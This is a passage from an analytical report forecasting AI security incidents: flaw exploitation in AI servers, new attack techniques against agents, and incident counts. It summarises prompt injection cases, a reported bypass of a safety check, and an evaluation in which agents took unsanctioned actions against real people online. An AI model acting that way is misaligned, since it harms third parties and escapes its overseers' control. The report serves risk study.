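The usual solution is to calculate a separate rate for each period. In their second and third years, the techniques had six first victims in about 37 technique-years, which gives a 15% chance per year. In years six to ten, they had three first victims in about 41 technique-years, or 7% per year. But the intervals are 6% to 27% for the earlier period and 1.5% to 16% for the later one. They overlap so much that these 21 techniques can't show whether the risk falls with age.

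## Making, adjusting and scoring the forecast

Based on the record as of December 2026, if a severe new flaw in a popular AI server has a working public exploit but no known attacks yet, it has about a 20% chance of being attacked within 30 days. A newly demonstrated technique against AI agents has about a 5% chance of having a documented victim within 12 months. The AI Incident Database will probably list about 54 agent and security incidents for 2027. All three ranges are wide, and each forecast depends on at least one input that is mostly judgement.

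### A new flaw in an AI server

Suppose that on 7 December 2026 the makers of an open-source AI server disclose a flaw that outsiders can exploit without a password. Many organisations expose the server to the internet. A patch is available, independent testers have confirmed that a published exploit works, and nobody has reported an attack. The question is whether CISA's or VulnCheck's catalogue, checked on 6 April 2027, will contain evidence of exploitation dated 6 January 2027 or earlier. Attempts on decoys count as exploitation, so a yes wouldn't show that anyone lost anything.

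The earlier estimate was that attackers use about 10% of flaws with a confirmed exploit. That includes flaws already under attack at disclosure, which this question excludes. In the largest group of firms that Mosk studied, these made up 41% of exploited flaws. Removing them from 100 flaws with a working exploit leaves 96, of which attackers later start to use about 6, or 6%. Mandiant's 2023 figure is 28%, but 70% of its exploited flaws were zero-days, and removing those leaves about 8 in 80, or 10%. The midpoint, 8%, is a reasonable estimate.

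Attackers exploited 56% of the n-days in Mandiant's sample within a month, while Mosk's figures imply only about 20%. Mandiant's sample is closer to a severe flaw like this one, so the calculation uses 50%, which gives a base rate of 8% × 50% = 4%.

Forecasters next adjust for how easy the flaw is to attack. Multiplying a probability directly can push it past 100%, so they multiply the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 4% chance is odds of 4 to 96. Multiplying those odds by 6 gives 24 to 96, or a 20% chance.

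The factor of 6 is a judgement. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test of EPSS scores, CISA later listed the top-ranked 5% of flaws eight times as often as the average flaw. But EPSS and the 8% above both take public exploit code into account, so using the full factor of eight would count the exploit twice. On the other hand, a flaw that needs no password may be more dangerous than most of that top 5%.

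| Input | Low | Central | High | Forecast if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share exploited after disclosure | 3% | 8% | 10% | 8% to 24% |
| Fraction of those exploited within 30 days | 20% | 50% | 60% | 9% to 23% |
| Odds multiplier for an easy, exposed target | 2 | 6 | 15 | 8% to 38% |

The multiplier has the largest effect on the forecast and the least evidence behind it. A rate measured from comparable flaws could replace it. Attackers have used at least four Langflow flaws since 2025, which would be a rate of 40% if Langflow had ten flaws of similar severity in that time, or 10% if it had 40. Listing every severe flaw in five or six popular AI servers and checking each one against the catalogues would take a few days, and would improve this forecast more than refining any other input.

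The chance of documented harm is far lower. If a third of the attacks led to a victim within the 30 days, and a fifth of those victims became publicly known within the following 90 days, the forecast would be 20% × 1/3 × 1/5, or 1.3%. Both fractions are guesses, but even generous guesses would give a forecast below 10%.

### How far to depart from the base rate

The multipliers below are rough limits for a single factor. Nobody has measured them for AI systems.

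| Factor | Raises the odds | Lowers the odds | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Success yields money, credentials or computing power | Success yields only a wrong answer | 0.5 to 2 |
| Exposed targets | A scan finds thousands of them | Most are on private networks | 0.5 to 2 |
| Agent privileges | The agent can run commands or pay without approval | The agent can only read and summarise | 0.3 to 3 |
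| Ease of automation | One person can repeat the attack unchanged | Each target needs expert work | 0.3 to 3 |
| Available fixes | Each owner has to install the patch | The vendor has already fixed its hosted product | Near 0 to 1.5 |

These factors overlap. An agent that can make payments is profitable to attack because it has that permission, so counting both privileges and payoff often counts the same fact twice. Automation matters mainly when the attack can be repeated on many targets. A forecaster who starts from 3% and doubles the odds for each of the four factors gets 33%. Treating the factors as two pairs and doubling the odds once for each pair gives 11%.

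Before adjusting for a factor, a forecaster can check whether it would still change the forecast if the other factors were already known, and how common it is in the reference class. If most past cases were exposed to the internet, the base rate already reflects exposure, and only unusually high or low exposure justifies an adjustment. Similarly, the n-day figures come from flaws that had patches, so they already reflect the existence of a patch.

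CISA's June 2026 order ranks flaws by several of the same features. One of its criteria, evidence of exploitation, doesn't belong in this calculation because it is the outcome the forecaster is trying to predict.

It is also sensible to keep the combined multiplier below about 10 unless a count of similar cases supports a higher one, because good reasons to raise the forecast are easy to find under every heading, as they were for attacks on cars in 2015.

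### A new technique against AI agents

The second forecast is about whether a new attack technique will cause documented harm by the end of 2027, according to reports published by 31 March 2028. The technique must be one that researchers first demonstrate on a widely used AI agent in December 2026. Rewording an old prompt injection doesn't count as a new technique.

None of the 21 techniques in the previous section had a documented victim in its first year. Zero is not a sensible forecast, so the calculation adds weak outside evidence of one event in ten technique-years. That rate is somewhat below the same techniques' rate in their second and third years. The Gamma–Poisson formula then gives a 1 − 31/32, or 3.1%, chance that a technique will have a documented victim in its first year.

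The first adjustment halves the odds, because most of the 21 techniques are famous and have probably been used against real victims more often than an ordinary demonstration. The second multiplies the odds by five, because attacks on agents can be easy to try and quick to copy, as the Cline case showed. That gives 7.5%. The third allows for some victims not being public by the deadline. If 70% are public by then, the forecast is 5.2%.

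| Input | Low | Central | High | Forecast if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year base rate | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 3% to 10% |
| Correction for famous cases | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2% to 10% |
| Odds multiplier for agents | 2 | 5 | 12 | 2% to 11% |
| Share of victims public in time | 40% | 70% | 90% | 3% to 7% |

The high base rate of 6% comes from a looser definition of a separate technique. If an attack through text in a GitHub issue counts as its own technique, the Cline intrusion came about six months after Trail of Bits' demonstration, and one technique in 22 had a victim within its first year.

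The main reason not to use a multiplier above five is that defences are improving. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 indirect prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automatic safety check. It also reports a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email assistant.

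The 720 attempts used only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks. If the scenarios are treated as the sample, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 4%, and a real attacker would look for the scenario that works. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported bypassing the same safety check with a technique that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed hostile instructions. That makes it more relevant to this forecast, which is about new techniques that tests of old ones may not cover.

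### Incidents recorded for 2027

The third question is how many incidents dated 2027 the AI Incident Database will list on 31 March 2028 under the agent and security headings of Atherton's quarterly lists. Between February and July 2026, the database added 23 incidents under those headings, a rate of 46 a year.

The growth rate is the hardest part to estimate. The total for all incidents showed no clear trend after correction for late entries, which is a reason to assume no growth. But companies are giving more agents more permissions, and journalists are paying more attention to them, both of which could raise the count. The forecast uses a growth factor of 1.3 as a compromise. About 90% of the year's incidents should be in the database by the end of March, so the forecast is 46 × 1.3 × 0.9, or about 54.

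| Input | Low | Central | High | Forecast if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the starting half-year | 15 | 23 | 34 | 35 to 80 |
| Growth factor | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2 | 33 to 83 |
| Share recorded by the deadline | 75% | 90% | 95% | 45 to 57 |

A Poisson distribution with a mean of 54 puts 80% of outcomes between about 45 and 63. That range assumes the rate is known exactly. Allowing for the small starting count and uncertain growth widens it to roughly 33 to 87.

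More elaborate models are unlikely to help with so little data. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, tried to predict daily sightings of individual flaws, counting online posts and exploit code as well as detected attacks. They began with SARIMAX, a standard method that projects a series from its past values, any seasonal pattern and outside variables. SARIMAX usually needs 50 to 100 observations, but they typically had 10 to 15 days of data.

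After a sudden spike in sightings, the model could forecast a decline to below zero, and its confidence intervals often spanned several orders of magnitude. A logarithmic transformation reduced the problem of negative forecasts but did not narrow the intervals. Adding each flaw's severity score helped little because the score hardly changes from day to day.

Poisson regression, which can't produce negative counts, was steadier than SARIMAX, particularly with weekly totals. It still overestimated later sightings of one flaw when Bonhomme and Dulaunoy withheld the most recent data. For short series, they recommend a rolling average or a curve that decays from the peak. They illustrated the models on three flaws, mostly with charts, and gave no overall error score, so their results give more reason to avoid SARIMAX than to choose any particular replacement. The incident database has only a few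 comparable quarters, which is another reason to prefer a simple rate with a wide range.

The choice of growth rate also mattered most in *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open about the OECD monitor's healthcare total for February to May 2026. The total for the same months had risen from 59 in 2024 to 103 in 2025. The same percentage growth would have brought it to about 180 in 2026. An early crowd forecast gave a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134 and only 2% to 165 or more, so the crowd thought growth would probably slow sharply.

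Forecasting would be easier if the databases published their own corrected totals. At a US government workshop in May 2026, McGregor proposed building such "nowcasting" measures (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

### Whether AI is shortening the lag

All three forecasts could be too low if AI removes the work that holds attackers back. After a disclosure, attackers still have to turn the description into a reliable attack, and recent models are much better at doing this. Mosk cites a US government test of exploit writing in which Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time scored 38.1 and 40.7. In a British test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

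Agents can also carry out long attacks outside a simulation. Willison describes a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, sometimes against real people and organisations. The institute found 19 instances in 122 attempts. As far as it knows, none succeeded or caused harm, so the episode shows how little effort it now takes to attempt an attack but provides little evidence about victims.

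The main evidence that attackers have limited capacity is that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed near 200 per half-year while disclosures surged. Even with a working exploit, attackers also have to choose victims, get past their defences and turn access into money.

The two accounts are compatible for easy flaws, where AI may bring the first attempt forward by days without adding many victims. They differ on what should happen in 2027. If AI is removing the main constraint, the number of flaws exploited within 31 days should rise well above 200. Attackers should also start exploiting difficult flaws within days, rather than the four months they needed for the Fortinet flaw in 2023. A count over about 240 in the first half of 2027 would be hard to attribute to chance if VulnCheck's sources stay roughly the same.

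If capacity still limits attackers, the count should stay near 200 even as disclosures and exploit code keep growing. Mosk found that outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code moved much of their effort to other vendors' products. Disclosures in those products may therefore rise, and the share exploited may fall, even if the attacks don't change.

Some popular indicators are inconclusive. More attempts on decoys may only mean more scanning, and a falling median lag may only reflect more new flaws.

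### How earlier predictions turned out

Simon Willison has been unusually open about his record as a forecaster. In September 2025 he quoted his own remark to *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way (Willison, 2025). That December, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), he worried that nobody would take the problem seriously without a headline case.

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within the year. The name refers to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after its operators had grown used to taking risks. He added that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, "and every six months it doesn't happen". In August 2026 he still considered the prediction open and hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

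The prediction has no threshold, so two people could disagree about whether it came true. The Cline intrusion involved a coding agent, but Willison noted that the attacker did nothing more dangerous than add OpenClaw. The theft through a trading bot in May 2026 was larger. Zealynx's *Indirect prompt injection* values it at $150,000 to $200,000 and gives the public transaction's identifier, so outsiders can at least check that the transfer took place. Neither case comes near the millions that Willison mentioned in 2025.

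Forecasters also expected harm from AI agents too soon. Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) asked when someone would first report significant real-world harm from a language model set up to act on its own. The median forecast among 43 people was 5 May 2024, and they gave a 75% chance of a report before 13 January 2025. The question was still awaiting resolution in November 2025. If Anthropic's August 2025 report of extortion against at least 17 organisations qualifies, the median was about 15 months too early. The forecasters gave roughly a 20% chance of a first report between January 2025 and the end of 2026, so they considered this outcome unlikely but far from ruled out.

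Crowds did better on questions about disasters with high thresholds.

| Question | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattack using language models before 2025 | 0.4% | No |
| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, attributed to an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | 0.5% | No |
| State-backed AI cyberattack that disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026 | 4% | No |

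The top row is Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). According to Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a copy of the question, it required a death, $10 million in damage, or the shutdown of a medical facility, government facility or large company. The second row is *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), which dschwarz and will_aldred wrote for Metaculus.

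The third, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), required less damage, since a two-hour outage could be enough. But it also required substantial use of AI and credible attribution to a state. Because all three conditions must be met, the question is less likely to resolve yes than any one of them suggests.

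Three correct "no" forecasts are weak evidence of skill. The crowds' probabilities implied about 0.05 "yes" outcomes in total, and forecasters who had said 0% every time would have looked just as good. These are also final forecasts, made when almost no time remained.

The wave of attacks that some expected from AI-discovered flaws hadn't appeared by mid-2026 either. Garrity concluded that the warnings were overhyped relative to the evidence, but they gave no date, so the absence of a wave by then doesn't prove them wrong.

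### Scoring

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower scores are better. For the RAND Forecasting Initiative question, the crowd's 4% scored (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016. Forecasts of 30% and 50% would have scored 0.09 and 0.25. If the attack had happened, the three forecasts would have scored 0.92, 0.49 and 0.25.

Honest probabilities earn the best average score in the long run, but the advantage takes longer to show when events are rare. If the true chance is 4%, a forecaster who says 4% can expect an average score of 0.0384, only slightly better than the 0.0400 expected for one who always says 0%. It would take a very large number of questions to tell them apart. It helps to score a forecast made on a fixed day, such as the day the question opened, and to compare the result with the score for quoting only the base rate.

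Repeated warnings can be scored too. Suppose two people forecast the chance of a headline attack in each of seven half-years, and one happens only in the last. A forecaster who says 50% every time averages 0.25. One who says 10% every time scores 0.01 six times and 0.81 once, which averages 0.12. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster did better even though the attack eventually came. Willison gave no probabilities, so nobody can score his predictions this way.

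A forecaster can turn the range for the incident count into a yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be more than 60 incidents. The forecast above implies about a 39% chance that there will be. With enough count forecasts, the forecaster can also check whether about 80% of outcomes fall inside the 80% ranges.

### Updating when nothing has been reported

A lack of reported attacks should lower a forecast only to the extent that an attack would have been reported by now. Decoys make attacks on the AI server visible quickly. The forecast is that 20 out of 100 such flaws will be attacked within 30 days. If 14 of those attacks would normally be public by day 10, the other 86 flaws would have no reports by then, and 6 of them would still count as attacked within the 30 days. The chance for a flaw with no reports by day 10 is therefore 6 in 86, or 7%, down from 20%.

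The forecast for a technique against agents should fall more slowly while no victim has been reported. The forecast is that about 5 in 100 such techniques will have a qualifying victim. Harm takes time and reports take longer, so perhaps only one of the five would be public after six months. The chance after six quiet months is then 4 in 99, or about 4%. A forecaster who assumed that half of the five would be public by then would lower it to 2.6%. If three of the five would be public after a year, the chance of a qualifying report in the last three months, following a quiet year, is 2 in 97, or about 2%.

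The count forecast should also move gradually. About 65% of the agent and security incidents from a given quarter seem to reach the database by the end of that quarter, so the forecast implies about ten entries for January to March 2027 by 31 March. One quarter is a small sample, so the update should combine the new count with the original range, which carries about as much weight as eight observed incidents. If there are 18 entries, the Gamma–Poisson method puts the final count at about 79, compared with about 100 from dividing by 65% and scaling up to a full year. If there are only four, it gives about 37.
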